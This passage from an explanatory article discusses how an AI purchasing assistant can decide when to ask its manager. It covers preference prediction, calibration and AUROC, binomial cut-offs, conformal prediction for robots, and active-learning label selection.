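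A system that knows little about a person tends to predict what most people would choose, which can make it look more accurate than it is. If 60% of people would allow a request, a system that predicts the majority choice is wrong about the other 40%. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (Groschupp, Lain et al., 2025) collected 14,682 decisions about phone permissions from 307 people. Without any information about the user, six language models agreed with the majority on 75% to 86% of the tasks, but two of those models agreed with individual users only about 67% of the time.

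Participants had also written a short statement of their privacy preferences. Including it in the prompt raised overall agreement to about 70%, but the change for individuals ranged from a fall of 33 percentage points to a rise of 55. Some of the people whose agreement fell most had written strict statements and then allowed a lot, or had written permissive ones and then allowed little. Adding eight of a person's actual decisions did not improve overall agreement, whereas adding histories did in the study by Wu and colleagues, perhaps partly because that study had removed people's less settled answers. The two models that Groschupp and colleagues personalised, GPT-4o and Mistral Medium 3, are now old, and newer ones may use the same information better.

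Research on simulating individual people has found the same pull towards the average. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues studied 1,052 US adults and asked a language model to answer survey questions as a particular person would. In a test on 200 of them, a simulation given only a person's demographics, such as age, race and political party, matched that person's answers 61% of the time and those of a generic simulation, of nobody in particular, 75% of the time. A simulation given the person's survey answers and a two-hour interview matched the person 73% of the time and the generic simulation 64% of the time. Even detailed simulations can make people too alike. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), simulated people had nearly the right average scores on scales of thinking style, but their scores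 varied less than those of the real people.

A permission system has to decide whose preferences to follow. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, note that many recent proposals apply one security policy to every user of an agent, although users' needs differ. A shared policy is a reasonable starting point for a new purchasing manager, provided the assistant treats it as weak evidence of what that manager would choose and keeps its confidence low until the manager has answered some questions.

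### The limit set by people's own inconsistency

More data can't make a prediction perfect if the person would answer the same question differently next week. Researchers measure this consistency, called test-retest agreement, by asking the question twice and counting how often the answers match.

- Participants in the study by Park and colleagues repeated the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes, after two weeks. They gave the same answer 79.5% of the time. The interview-and-survey simulation matched their first answers 72.8% of the time, and a model trained on other participants' answers to the same questions reached 75.2%. Choosing the most common answer for everyone gave 59.3%.
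- In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of over 2,000 people's answers to more than 500 questions, average retest accuracy was 81.7%, with partial credit for numerical answers that came close. Simulations of the same people reached 71.7%, according to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026).
- In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot responses and repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. Agreement was 73.9% where the first preference had been strong and 58.6% where it had been slight.

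The last sample is small, but it suggests that weak preferences are less stable and therefore harder to predict. An assistant that records how strongly the manager felt could give weak preferences less weight.

Predictions of a person's choices can be more accurate than the person's retest agreement, which is how often they give the same answer when asked again. Suppose the manager has a 90% chance of approving each request in a set, independently each time. Two answers to the same request match with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, but an assistant that always predicts "approve" is right 90% of the time.

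Now suppose the manager is completely consistent on 64% of requests and effectively tosses a coin on the other 36%. Two answers again match 82% of the time, because half of the coin tosses agree by chance. This time no assistant can be right more than 82% of the time. For yes-or-no answers with retest agreement *r*, and no real change of mind in between, the best possible accuracy lies between

*r* and (1 + √(2*r* − 1))/2.

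Both managers have the same retest agreement, but the assistant should treat them differently. The first manager has the same 10% chance of disagreeing with the assistant on every request, so no cut-off can separate the safe requests from the risky ones. The second decides 64% of requests consistently, so the assistant can settle those without any disagreement and consider asking about the rest.

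More answers can remove some of the assistant's doubt (the reducible uncertainty), but not the doubt that comes from the manager's own inconsistency. In the 2017 phone study, the classifier still had low-confidence predictions for ten of the 131 people after 12 answers, and its median accuracy for those ten was about 60%. Wijesekera and colleagues suggest limiting how many prompts such users get and accepting more mistakes if further answers don't help. That is sensible for minor permissions, but if the manager is inconsistent about $10,000 deposits, the stakes may justify asking every time, perhaps with more information in the question.

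Whether the assistant should ask also depends on why the person's choices are inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines cases where the same person gave different ratings to an identical chatbot response. It classes 57% of them as cases where nobody could plausibly have a stable preference, such as a greeting in reply to "Hello". In another 32%, people could reasonably judge the response in more than one way. For example, one person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another. The assistant can choose either of two folder colours if the manager has no real preference between them. But if the manager sometimes judges training requests by cost and sometimes by staff morale, the assistant would do better to ask which matters more this quarter.

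A person's first answer may also differ from their considered judgement. Groschupp and colleagues showed participants some of the model's decisions along with its reasons. Participants accepted 49% of the decisions that contradicted their own choice about whether to allow access. They accepted 60% when they had first allowed access, but only 27% when they had first refused it. Some had probably overlooked something, but others may simply have found the explanation persuasive, and the study could not separate the two. An assistant that learns only from first answers will also learn the careless ones. Olejnik and colleagues acknowledge that their system will make poor privacy decisions if its user does.

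People's accounts of themselves may be a poor guide to what they do with money. Park and colleagues also had participants play economic games with real payments, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulation based on interviews and surveys was off by 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28, while participants' own choices differed by 0.21 when they repeated the games. The manager's past purchase decisions are therefore probably better evidence for the assistant than an interview about their attitude to spending.

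### When preferences change

A different answer can also mean that the person has changed their mind. In the 2018 field study, 64% of participants contradicted their first answer about the same app and type of data at least once. Ask-on-first-use misses such changes unless the user goes into the settings. A contradiction alone isn't enough to show whether the person's preference, the situation or only their attention has changed.

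One remedy is to update the model after each answer. Wijesekera and colleagues simulated this with data from their 131 participants, feeding in answers in the order they arrived. The model reached 93.8% accuracy on the last fifth of the answers. The study lasted only six weeks, so it provides little evidence about changes over years.

An assistant can also give recent answers more weight, but then it has less evidence to work with. If the manager approves 90% of a certain kind of request, an estimate from 200 answers has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, compared with nearly 7 for an estimate from the latest 20. Older answers are worth keeping while the manager's habits are stable, but after a budget cut they can make the assistant confident in wrong predictions. A known event such as a new budget is therefore a good reason to lower the assistant's confidence before any prediction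 has failed.

Gradual changes come without such a warning. To keep the model up to date, Olejnik and colleagues propose that the system continue to ask some questions at random, and ask more often when its estimated error is high. If the manager stops approving business-class flights, the assistant can learn this from one of these questions rather than from a complaint about a ticket it has already bought.

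## Testing the confidence and setting the cut-off

Before the purchasing assistant acts on its confidence, its designer has to compare that confidence with the manager's answers. One test is whether the stated probabilities match how often the assistant is right. Another is whether the assistant is right more often when its confidence is higher. A confidence score can do well on one test and badly on the other.

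### Honest probabilities and good rankings

A predictor is calibrated if its predictions at 90% confidence are right nine times in ten, and likewise at every other level. The usual measure of how far it falls short is the expected calibration error. The designer sorts past predictions into bands of similar confidence and finds the gap in each band between the average confidence and the share that were right. The calibration error is the average gap, with each band weighted by its number of predictions *n* out of the total *N*:

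calibration error = Σ (*n*/*N*) × |average confidence − share right|.

Suppose the assistant made 600 predictions at about 98% confidence, of which 96% were right, and 400 at about 80%, of which 70% were right. The gaps are 2 and 10 percentage points, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.10, or 0.052.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence ranks correct predictions above wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every correct prediction has higher confidence than every wrong one.

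Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a model can reduce its calibration error towards zero by always reporting its overall accuracy. An assistant that is right about 90% of requests and reports 90% for each one is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5. With any cut-off, it would handle either all requests automatically or none.

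The opposite case is a model with poor probabilities but a useful ranking. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it rated itself at least 50% likely to solve. On the 87 problems that remained after an audit, its average stated chance of success was 62%, but it solved only nine, or 10%. Its calibration error was 0.513, but its AUROC was 0.714. It solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or higher and 5 of the other 70. The AUROC is a rough figure because there were only nine successes, but the ratings would have helped someone choose which problems to try first.

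How much each property matters depends on how the designer sets the cut-off. The cost rule compares confidence directly with 1 − *c*/*L*, so it needs calibrated probabilities. If the designer instead picks the cut-off from a record of how often the assistant was wrong above each confidence level, only the order of the scores matters.

This also limits what recalibration can do. If predictions stated at 98% turn out to be right 82% of the time, the designer can read "98%" as 82%. That corrects the probability, but it can't separate the right predictions from the wrong ones within the group. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, prove that recalibration that keeps the scores in the same order doesn't change how many cases their method can safely automate. To fix bad ranking, the designer needs a different score. Calibrated probabilities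 are still useful when the stakes vary, because a $20 order and a $200 order need different cut-offs and there may be too few past cases to set each one from the record.

### Scores from a language model

A language model that predicts the manager's answer can supply a confidence score in several ways:

- The answer probability is the probability the model computes for the word "approve" or "decline" as its next word.
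- The stated confidence is a percentage the model gives when the prompt asks for one.
- With simulated annotators, the developer prompts the model several times, each time with past answers from a different person, and averages the resulting probabilities. The average is low when the simulated people disagree.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, introduced the last of these and compared all three. Their models had to predict which of two chatbot responses most human raters preferred. These are the results for GPT-4-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, on a set of responses called AlpacaEval:

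| Score | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.217 | 0.642 |
| Stated confidence | 0.215 | 0.550 |
| Simulated annotators | 0.095 | 0.723 |

Simulated annotators cut the calibration error by more than half but barely changed accuracy, which rose from 72.4% to 73.4%. When Jung and colleagues replaced the example answers with random ones, the calibration error still fell to 0.113. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from averaging over several different prompts rather than from simulating people.

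That helps a system with only one person to ask. The purchasing assistant could predict each answer five times, using a different sample of the manager's past decisions each time, and average the results. The version closest to this used only the majority's answer to each example and had a calibration error of 0.106.

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) tested four open-weight models on similar comparisons and found a different order for the three scores. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.45 to 0.50, so it was useless for ranking, yet its calibration error was lower than that of the answer probability in most of the tests. A designer who looked only at calibration error would have picked the wrong score. The paper proposes showing the model each pair of responses in both orders and averaging the two probabilities, because models tend to favour one position. This method ranked predictions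 better than simulated annotators in all six comparisons, and it used two runs of the model instead of five.

Those models date from 2024, and stated confidence works much better in newer ones that reason before answering. Gan and colleagues had models judge whether an AI agent had completed its task. On web tasks, the probabilities stated by GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 had AUROCs of 0.929 and 0.905. Running Claude Sonnet 5 ten times and counting its votes gave an AUROC of only 0.686. Repeating the same prompt is a cruder method than simulating different people, so this doesn't show that simulated annotators would do worse on the newer models.

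A confidence score that works well on one task may not work well on another. On records of agents using software tools, the AUROC of GPT-5.6 Sol fell to 0.794. With errors limited to 10% of automatically rejected records, it could have handled 70% of the web tasks but none of the tool-use tasks. A far smaller model, which Gan and colleagues had trained on labelled examples of such judgements, could have handled 59% of the web tasks and 30% of the tool-use tasks.

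Newer models aren't reliably calibrated either. In the question-answering tests in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers with at least 90% confidence. In one set of 123 such answers, its average confidence was 98.5%, but it was right 82.9% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated under the same conditions and slightly overconfident when the evidence was buried. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that larger models were consistently better calibrated than smaller ones of the same generation, but newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

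Average calibration error across all confidence levels can also mislead, since a cut-off only concerns the top of the range. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) measured almost the same overall error for GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, between 0.12 and 0.13. But at the highest of five confidence levels, the errors were 0.008 for GPT-5.2, 0.05 for Claude and 0.12 for Gemini, which made GPT-5.2 the best of the three for deciding when to skip a question.

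A designer is unlikely to find these figures in a model's documentation. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked at the reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and none gave any measure of calibration. Published rates of agreement with people can't replace that measure. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) found that 27 of 54 models agreed with expert raters about as well as the experts agreed with each other, or more consistently. Such a model still makes mistakes, and its rate of agreement doesn't show which answers are wrong.

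### Confusing one option with another

A model can also fail to detect that a request is ambiguous. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studied a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI picks it out from 24 similar ones. GPT-4.1 chose correctly 53% of the time, but the probability it computed for its choice averaged 97%. Asking it separately how likely each piece was to be the right one reduced the calibration error from 0.44 to 0.15. The new probabilities were no better at ranking correct choices above wrong ones, though, with an AUROC of about 0.65 for both scores.

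The researchers also measured the entropy of those separate estimates, which is high when they are spread over many pieces. For GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, entropy predicted mistakes with an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.66. A system that asked whenever entropy was above its median would have caught 57% to 68% of the wrong choices, but also asked about 41% to 48% of the correct ones.

A comparison of vague instructions with confusing boards shows why. When the instructions became vaguer, the models made more mistakes and their entropy rose. When the researchers added pieces that looked like the target, errors rose from 19% to 50% but entropy barely changed. The model often switched its top choice to one of the lookalikes, with almost as much confidence as in the target, rather than spreading its belief over them. If two suppliers sell toner cartridges with almost the same part number, the purchasing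 assistant could choose the wrong one with almost as much confidence as the right one. A rule that checks the catalogue for near-duplicates would be a better trigger for a question than the model's uncertainty.

Warnings on the wrong cases also do little to help people. In an experiment with 210 participants, people accepted 78% of wrong placements when they saw the AI's original messages. When the messages described the chosen piece precisely and expressed doubt about roughly half of the mistakes, people accepted 36% of wrong placements and 74% of correct ones. When the doubt was instead based on the model's own entropy, they accepted 50% of wrong placements and 60% of correct ones.

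### Choosing a cut-off from past decisions

Since no score can be trusted in advance, the designer should choose the cut-off using a calibration set, a collection of past cases with the manager's answers that the assistant has not trained on. Jung and colleagues give a procedure for doing this with any confidence score.

The designer first chooses a target for the disagreement rate, normally from the cost rule, and a level of assurance that the true rate will meet it. The designer also lists the candidate cut-offs before looking at the results. Suppose the calibration set has 500 decisions, the target is 5%, the assurance is 90% and the candidate cut-offs are 0.99, 0.97 and 0.95.

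For each cut-off, the designer counts the cases at or above it, *n*, and the disagreements among them, *k*. The observed rate *k*/*n* may be low by luck, so the designer calculates an upper bound. This is the largest true rate *R* at which *k* or fewer disagreements would still occur at least 10% of the time. It is the solution of

Σ C(*n*, *i*) *R*^*i* (1 − *R*)^(*n* − *i*) = 0.10,

where the sum runs from *i* = 0 to *k*, and C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* cases out of *n*. The bound is exact because it uses the binomial distribution itself, which describes the number of disagreements in *n* independent cases, and not an approximation to it. A spreadsheet can compute it.

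| Cut-off | Cases at or above it | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper bound | Within 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 150 | 1 | 0.67% | 2.57% | yes |
| 0.97 | 250 | 6 | 2.40% | 4.17% | yes |
| 0.95 | 320 | 12 | 3.75% | 5.51% | no |

The designer tests the cut-offs from strictest to loosest, stops at the first one whose bound is above the target, and uses the last one that passed, which here is 0.97. Half of the 500 cases lie above it, so in a typical week the assistant would settle about 500 of the 1,000 requests and ask about the other 500. At a minute and a half each, those questions fit into the manager's 750 minutes. The manager would disagree with about 12 of the automatic decisions a week at the observed rate, or about 21 at the upper bound.

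The observed disagreement rate of 3.75% at 0.95 is only weak evidence that the true rate is below 5%. If the true rate were exactly 5%, chance alone would produce 12 or fewer disagreements in 320 cases about 19% of the time. It would produce 6 or fewer in 250 cases about 3% of the time.

A cut-off of 0.95 may also be too low. In the table, lowering it from 0.97 to 0.95 adds 70 automatic cases, and 6 of them (8.6%) are disagreements. If a mistake costs $20, automating these cases costs about $1.71 each, more than the $1 a question costs. The overall average hides this because it includes the safer cases above 0.97. Seventy cases are too few for a precise estimate, but a designer should look at the cases each step adds as well as the total.

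Working down in a fixed order is called fixed-sequence testing, and it limits the error that comes from trying several cut-offs. Each test has up to a 10% chance of passing a cut-off that is too low, so a designer who tested many and kept the most convenient one that passed would be wrong more often than that. In a fixed sequence, the designer can end up with a cut-off that is too low only if the first such cut-off on the list passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 10%. The usual alternative, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 10% among all the tests. With 40 candidate cut-offs, each test would get 0.25%, and neither 0.99 nor 0.97 would pass.

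Jung and colleagues tested the procedure on judgements of text summaries, using 1,000 random splits of the data, 500 calibration cases and a target of 90% agreement with people. Trusting GPT-4-turbo's confidence and setting the cut-off at 0.9 met the target in 42% of the runs. Choosing the lowest cut-off with an acceptable observed agreement rate met it in 47.5%. The full procedure, applied to a chain of three models, met it in 90.8%. Its coverage was 55.7%, only slightly below the 57.7% of the observed-rate method.

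The procedure works best if disagreement rises steadily as the cut-off falls. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, show that this pattern weakens when a model chooses among many options, because it has to spread its probability over them all. They measured how often a lower cut-off went with better agreement, on a scale where 0 is a perfect order and about 0.5 is random. For one model judging summaries, the figure was 0.14 with five options and 0.34 with twenty. When they had the model narrow the options to a short list and then measured its confidence within that list, the figure for twenty options fell to 0.02. An assistant choosing among twenty suppliers could make a short list in the same way.

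### How much assurance the data can support

The size of the calibration set limits how strict a target can be. Even with no disagreements, it takes 45 cases above a cut-off to show with 90% assurance that the disagreement rate there is below 5%. A 0.5% target, which suits requests where a mistake costs $200 and a question costs $1, takes 460 cases without a single disagreement. With only 500 past decisions, the assistant would have to keep asking about nearly all requests with stakes this high.

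If wrong approvals and wrong refusals do different amounts of harm, the designer should test approvals and refusals separately. Gan and colleagues do this for an automated judge that can pass or fail an agent's work. On their data, the judge could often meet the error limit when it failed work automatically, but rarely when it passed work automatically. Similarly, tests of a purchasing assistant might provide enough evidence to let it decline some requests without asking, but not enough to let it approve any.

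Badshah and colleagues offer a weaker guarantee that allows more automatic cases. It keeps the error rate within the target on average over all the calibration sets the designer might have drawn, while the stricter procedure gives 90% assurance for the set actually used. Their rule accepts a cut-off if the number of disagreements is at most the target rate times the number of cases, minus one. At a cut-off of 0.95, that limit is 0.05 × 320 − 1, or 15, so 12 disagreements pass and 64% of cases become automatic. The weaker guarantee may suit a company that sets hundreds of cut-offs for different managers and cares about the total number of errors. A single manager has only one calibration set, which may be unrepresentative, so the stricter procedure seems better.

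The system can also raise coverage by running a second automated check before it asks a person. Jung and colleagues start with a cheap model and pass a case to a stronger one only when the cheap model's confidence is below its cut-off. With a target of 85% agreement on chatbot conversations, GPT-4-turbo, the strongest model in the chain, handled only 17.5% of the chain's judgements. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) sends uncertain cases to a second mode of evaluation and shows that the exact binomial guarantee still holds with two cut-offs. The purchasing assistant might look up a supplier's delivery record when it is unsure, and ask the manager only if it is still unsure afterwards.

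### Prediction sets and robots that ask

With conformal prediction, the assistant produces a set of answers instead of the single answer used so far. The set contains the right answer with a chosen probability. If it has exactly one member, the assistant acts, and if it has more than one, the assistant asks a person.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses this in KnowNo, a system for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. If a person tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter, the robot should ask which one. A language model writes four possible next steps, KnowNo adds "an option not listed here", and the model computes a probability for each of the five.

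These probabilities may be badly calibrated, so KnowNo needs a calibration set too. The researchers collected 400 situations and labelled the correct option in each. To reach an 85% success rate, the basic method sorts the model's probabilities for the correct options from highest to lowest and takes the 341st, because 85% of 401 rounds up to 341. If that probability is 0.20, then in a new situation every option with a probability of at least 0.20 goes into the set.

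This reasoning does not assume that the model is good. If the new situation resembles the 400 old ones, the probability the model assigns to its correct option is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 401, so it has a 341/401, or 85%, chance of being in the top 341. KnowNo also makes the threshold slightly stricter, so that the guarantee has a 99% chance of holding for the particular calibration set used.

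Suppose an employee asks the purchasing assistant to "reorder toner". The assistant gives a probability of 0.62 to the usual supplier, 0.27 to a cheaper one and less than 0.20 to everything else. The set contains both suppliers, so the assistant asks the manager to choose between them. This question is easier to answer than an open one because the assistant has removed the unlikely options.

Tasks with several steps need a different calculation. If each step of a three-step task is independently right 95% of the time, the whole task succeeds only 86% of the time. The robot's earlier actions also affect the situations it faces later, so the steps are not independent samples. KnowNo therefore calibrates on whole tasks. It scores each task by the lowest probability the model gave the correct option at any step, and derives one threshold from those scores. If that lowest probability meets the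 threshold, the correct option meets it at every step, so the robot can apply the same threshold throughout without knowing the later steps in advance.

Ren and colleagues report that KnowNo reduced the need for human help by 10% to 24% compared with baseline methods. The main baseline assumes the model's probabilities are accurate and adds options, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability reaches a target. In 50 trials with a robot arm that sorted toy food, both methods planned correctly in 76% of cases. KnowNo asked for help at 58% of steps and the baseline at 72%. But KnowNo still asked at least once in 92% of the trials, so a person would have had to stay nearby for almost all of them.

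A weaker model makes the robot ask more often, but the guarantee still holds. In a kitchen task, KnowNo met its target even with GPT-3.5, which favoured the last two options on the list regardless of content. KnowNo would have asked in 86% of cases, compared with 67% when using a better model.

KnowNo guarantees that 85% of all tasks succeed, including those in which a person chose the next step, so it does not limit the disagreement rate. If the robot asks for help in half of the tasks and all of those succeed, the 15% that fail are all in the automatic half, where the failure rate is 30%. A designer who wants to limit mistakes among automatic cases should use the procedure of Jung and colleagues or test the one-member sets separately.

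Several later systems try to reduce unnecessary questions. *CoFineLLM* (2025) retrains the language model so that conformal prediction leaves it with fewer options, then calibrates as before. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) argues that vague scores force conformal prediction to produce large sets, which makes the robot ask too much. Before calibration, it has the model reason separately about what the user wants and what each action would lead to. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies the idea to models that control a robot's movements directly. It sets the threshold for asking by running complete tasks and recording whether they succeed, since a slightly uncertain movement early on can make the rest of the task fail.

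KnowNo also assumes that the person always answers correctly, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A manager who gets 2% of answers wrong could lower the success rate by up to two percentage points. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) addresses this weakness with a method intended to make questions easier to answer.

### What the guarantees assume

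All these guarantees assume that future cases resemble the calibration set. Statisticians call this exchangeability, meaning that if the old and new cases were shuffled together, no one could tell them apart. Small departures from this assumption may do little harm. When Jung and colleagues calibrated on responses from some chatbots and tested on responses from others, they still met their target in more than 90% of runs. The assumption is harder to defend when a system's own actions shape later cases, a problem that *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes in KnowNo. It also fails for unfamiliar requests, such as the first orders from a newly acquired office.

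The exact binomial bound also treats the cases as independent. Gan and colleagues show that this can be wrong when many agents attempt the same tasks, because the agents tend to succeed or fail together. On one set of web tasks, with a 20% limit on errors, the bound allowed a judge to settle 98% of cases. When the researchers redrew the tasks at random, the error rate exceeded the limit 17.5% of the time, although the method was supposed to keep this to at most 5%.

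Purchase requests repeat in the same way. A common rule of thumb divides the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the size of each group of related cases and *ρ* is the correlation within it. If the manager's past decisions come in groups of five near-identical orders with a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 3. The 250 cases above 0.97 then count as about 83, with 2 disagreements, and the upper bound rises from 4.2% to about 6.3%, so the cut-off of 0.97 would no longer pass. Gan and colleagues found this correction too crude for their data because it left almost nothing to automate. They instead redraw whole groups at random thousands of times and check how high the error rate goes. Their simulations support this method down to about 20 groups, but it has no exact proof for small samples.

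The procedure limits disagreement with whatever answers are in the calibration set, even if the manager clicked through those 500 past decisions in a hurry. To limit disagreement with the manager's considered judgement, the designer has to ask the manager to examine a sample of cases carefully. At a minute and a half each, 500 cases take 12 and a half hours, which the company can spread over several weeks.

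Finally, the target applies to the average over all automatic cases, not to each kind of case. Suppose 20 of the 250 cases above 0.97 are deposits to suppliers, and all 6 disagreements are among them. The overall rate is still 2.4%, but the manager disagrees with 30% of the deposits and none of the other 230 requests. Testing deposits separately would reveal this, although 20 cases are too few to show that deposits meet a 5% target, even with no disagreements. Until the assistant has more of the manager's answers about deposits, it should ask about every deposit.

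## Choosing which examples to have labelled

The assistant uses a cut-off to decide whether it needs the manager to settle the current request. The manager's answers can also help train the assistant. Suppose the company has 5,000 old purchase requests on file with no record of the decisions, and the manager agrees to label 200 of them "approve" or "decline" as training examples. These purchases are long past, so the labels are useful only for training, and the assistant should choose the requests whose labels will most improve its later predictions.

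Active learning usually works in rounds. The program trains on the labels it has, scores every unlabelled example, sends the highest-scoring ones to a person, and trains again on the larger set. Methods differ mainly in how they compute the score.

### Scores from a single model

The simplest methods pick the examples about which the current model is most uncertain:

- Least-confidence sampling picks the example whose most likely answer has the lowest probability.
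- Margin sampling picks the example with the smallest gap between its two most likely answers.
- Entropy sampling picks the example with the highest entropy, which takes every possible answer into account.

When there are only two possible answers, all three pick the example closest to 50%. With more answers they can differ. Suppose the manager can also ask for a cheaper quote, and the assistant gives these probabilities for three requests:

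| Request | Approve | Decline | Cheaper quote | Margin | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 1.16 |
| Desk | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 1.44 |
| Camera | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 1.52 |

Least-confidence sampling picks the desk, margin sampling the monitor and entropy sampling the camera. Margin sampling favours requests where the assistant's top two answers are close in probability, while entropy sampling favours those where it can't rule out any answer.

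### Disagreement in a committee

A prediction of 50% doesn't show whether more labels would reduce the doubt. The assistant may have seen too few similar requests, or the manager may decide such requests inconsistently.

Query by committee separates these cases by using several models. In the original version, which Lewis and Gale describe, the program draws two classifiers at random from all those that fit the labels so far, and a person labels only the examples on which the two disagree. A common practical version trains each committee member on a different random resample of the labelled data. The members tend to agree where there are many labels and differ where there are few.

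Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, derived a score for the information a label is expected to provide about the model. They called it BALD, for Bayesian active learning by disagreement. For a committee, it is

gain = *H*(average prediction) − average of *H*(each member's prediction),

where *H* is entropy. Suppose four members estimate the chance that the manager would approve two requests:

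| Request | Members' estimates | Entropy of the average | Average entropy of the members | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Footrest | 95%, 95%, 5%, 5% | 1 bit | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits |
| Team lunch | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |

The average is 50% for both, so any single-model score would rank them equally. A label for the footrest would be strong evidence against two of the four members, and training on it would change predictions for similar requests. A label for the lunch would fit all four members equally well, so it would be a poor use of one of the 200 training labels.

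*Galaxy Zoo* (2019), which uses BALD to classify galaxies, describes the ideal example as one with "confident disagreement between possible models". Houlsby and colleagues warn that sampling by entropy alone can lead a program to ask repeatedly about examples whose answers are noisy. Counting votes can have the same problem. If two members put the lunch at 51% and two at 49%, the vote splits two to two, as it does for the footrest.

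How well this separation works depends on the committee. If the request form doesn't record which project will pay, all four members may predict 50%, even though that fact would decide the matter. The doubt then looks irreducible, but a better form would remove it. Like entropy, BALD also doesn't account for the stakes, so it may favour a kind of request that the assistant receives once a year.

### How much selection can save

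Selection saves the most labels when the answers follow a sharp boundary. Suppose the archive contains 1,000 headset requests, sorted by price, and the manager approves every headset up to some price and declines the rest. The assistant asks about the 500th. If the answer is "approve", the boundary is higher, so it asks about the 750th, and so on. Each answer halves the range. The boundary could be in any of 1,001 places, and ten answers can distinguish 2¹⁰, or 1,024, so ten labels are enough to predict all 1,000 decisions. Labelling ten requests at random would leave about 165 undecided on average, and labelling 100 at random would still leave about 18.

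A similar saving is possible in theory for many other kinds of classifier. Lewis and Gale cite a proof that, with query by committee, the number of labels can grow only logarithmically with the number of examples examined, while the error falls almost as fast as if a person had labelled every example. The proof assumes that the labels contain no mistakes and that a perfect classifier exists.

Mistakes quickly reduce the saving. If the manager gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, the chance that all ten answers in the headset search are right is only 35%. Asking each question three times and taking the majority raises this to 75% but requires 30 labels. Asking five times raises it to 92% and requires 50. That is still far fewer than 1,000, but these percentages hold only if mistakes are independent and equally likely at every price. A manager is probably least consistent near the boundary,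 where most of the questions fall. If the manager approves about half of all headsets between $80 and $120, there is no sharp boundary to find.

Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error for Uncertainty Sampling*, worked out how the saving depends on the error that remains however many labels the model gets. They studied logistic regression, a simple statistical model, for which the information in a label is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the predicted probability of either answer. This is 0.25 at 50% but less than 0.01 at 99%. Uncertainty sampling picks examples near 50%, so each label provides close to the maximum. A random label provides the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over all examples. If the model is calibrated, that average lies between half the error rate and the full error rate. Dividing 0.25 by it gives

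1/(4 × error) < saving < 1/(2 × error),

where the saving is the number of random labels that one chosen label replaces. The exact result also needs some conditions on how the examples are distributed. With a remaining error of 5%, selection needs between a fifth and a tenth as many labels as random sampling. At 25%, it needs between half as many and just as many.

Their experiments followed the same pattern. On 21 public datasets, they started with 100 random labels and added selected ones until they had 1,000. The correlation between the saving and the inverse of the error was 0.79, and whenever the error was below 10%, selection cut the number of labels needed to a third or less. They had left out 11 datasets on which the model barely beat always guessing the most common answer, so the results provide little evidence about tasks that the model can hardly learn.

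Selection helps least with the requests that are hardest to predict. For the purchasing assistant, the formula suggests that selection would greatly reduce the number of labels needed for stationery requests, where the best achievable error might be 2%, but only slightly reduce the number for training requests, where the manager's inconsistency might keep that error at 20%.

### Results on real tasks

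Lewis and Gale reported one of the largest reductions in labelling, up to 500-fold. From a pool of 319,463 headlines, they started with three examples of a category and added four chosen ones at a time, for a total of 999. In most cases, random sampling needed at least 100,000 labels to match the result.

Two features of the experiment probably made the saving unusually large. Each category was rare, covering between 0.07% and 0.5% of headlines, so a random sample of 1,000 contained only a few positive examples. The classifier also made poor use of large training sets. For six of the ten categories, it did better with 999 chosen examples than with all 319,463, and Lewis and Gale suspected that it was using too many words as clues. With a better classifier, the large random samples would have been harder to beat.

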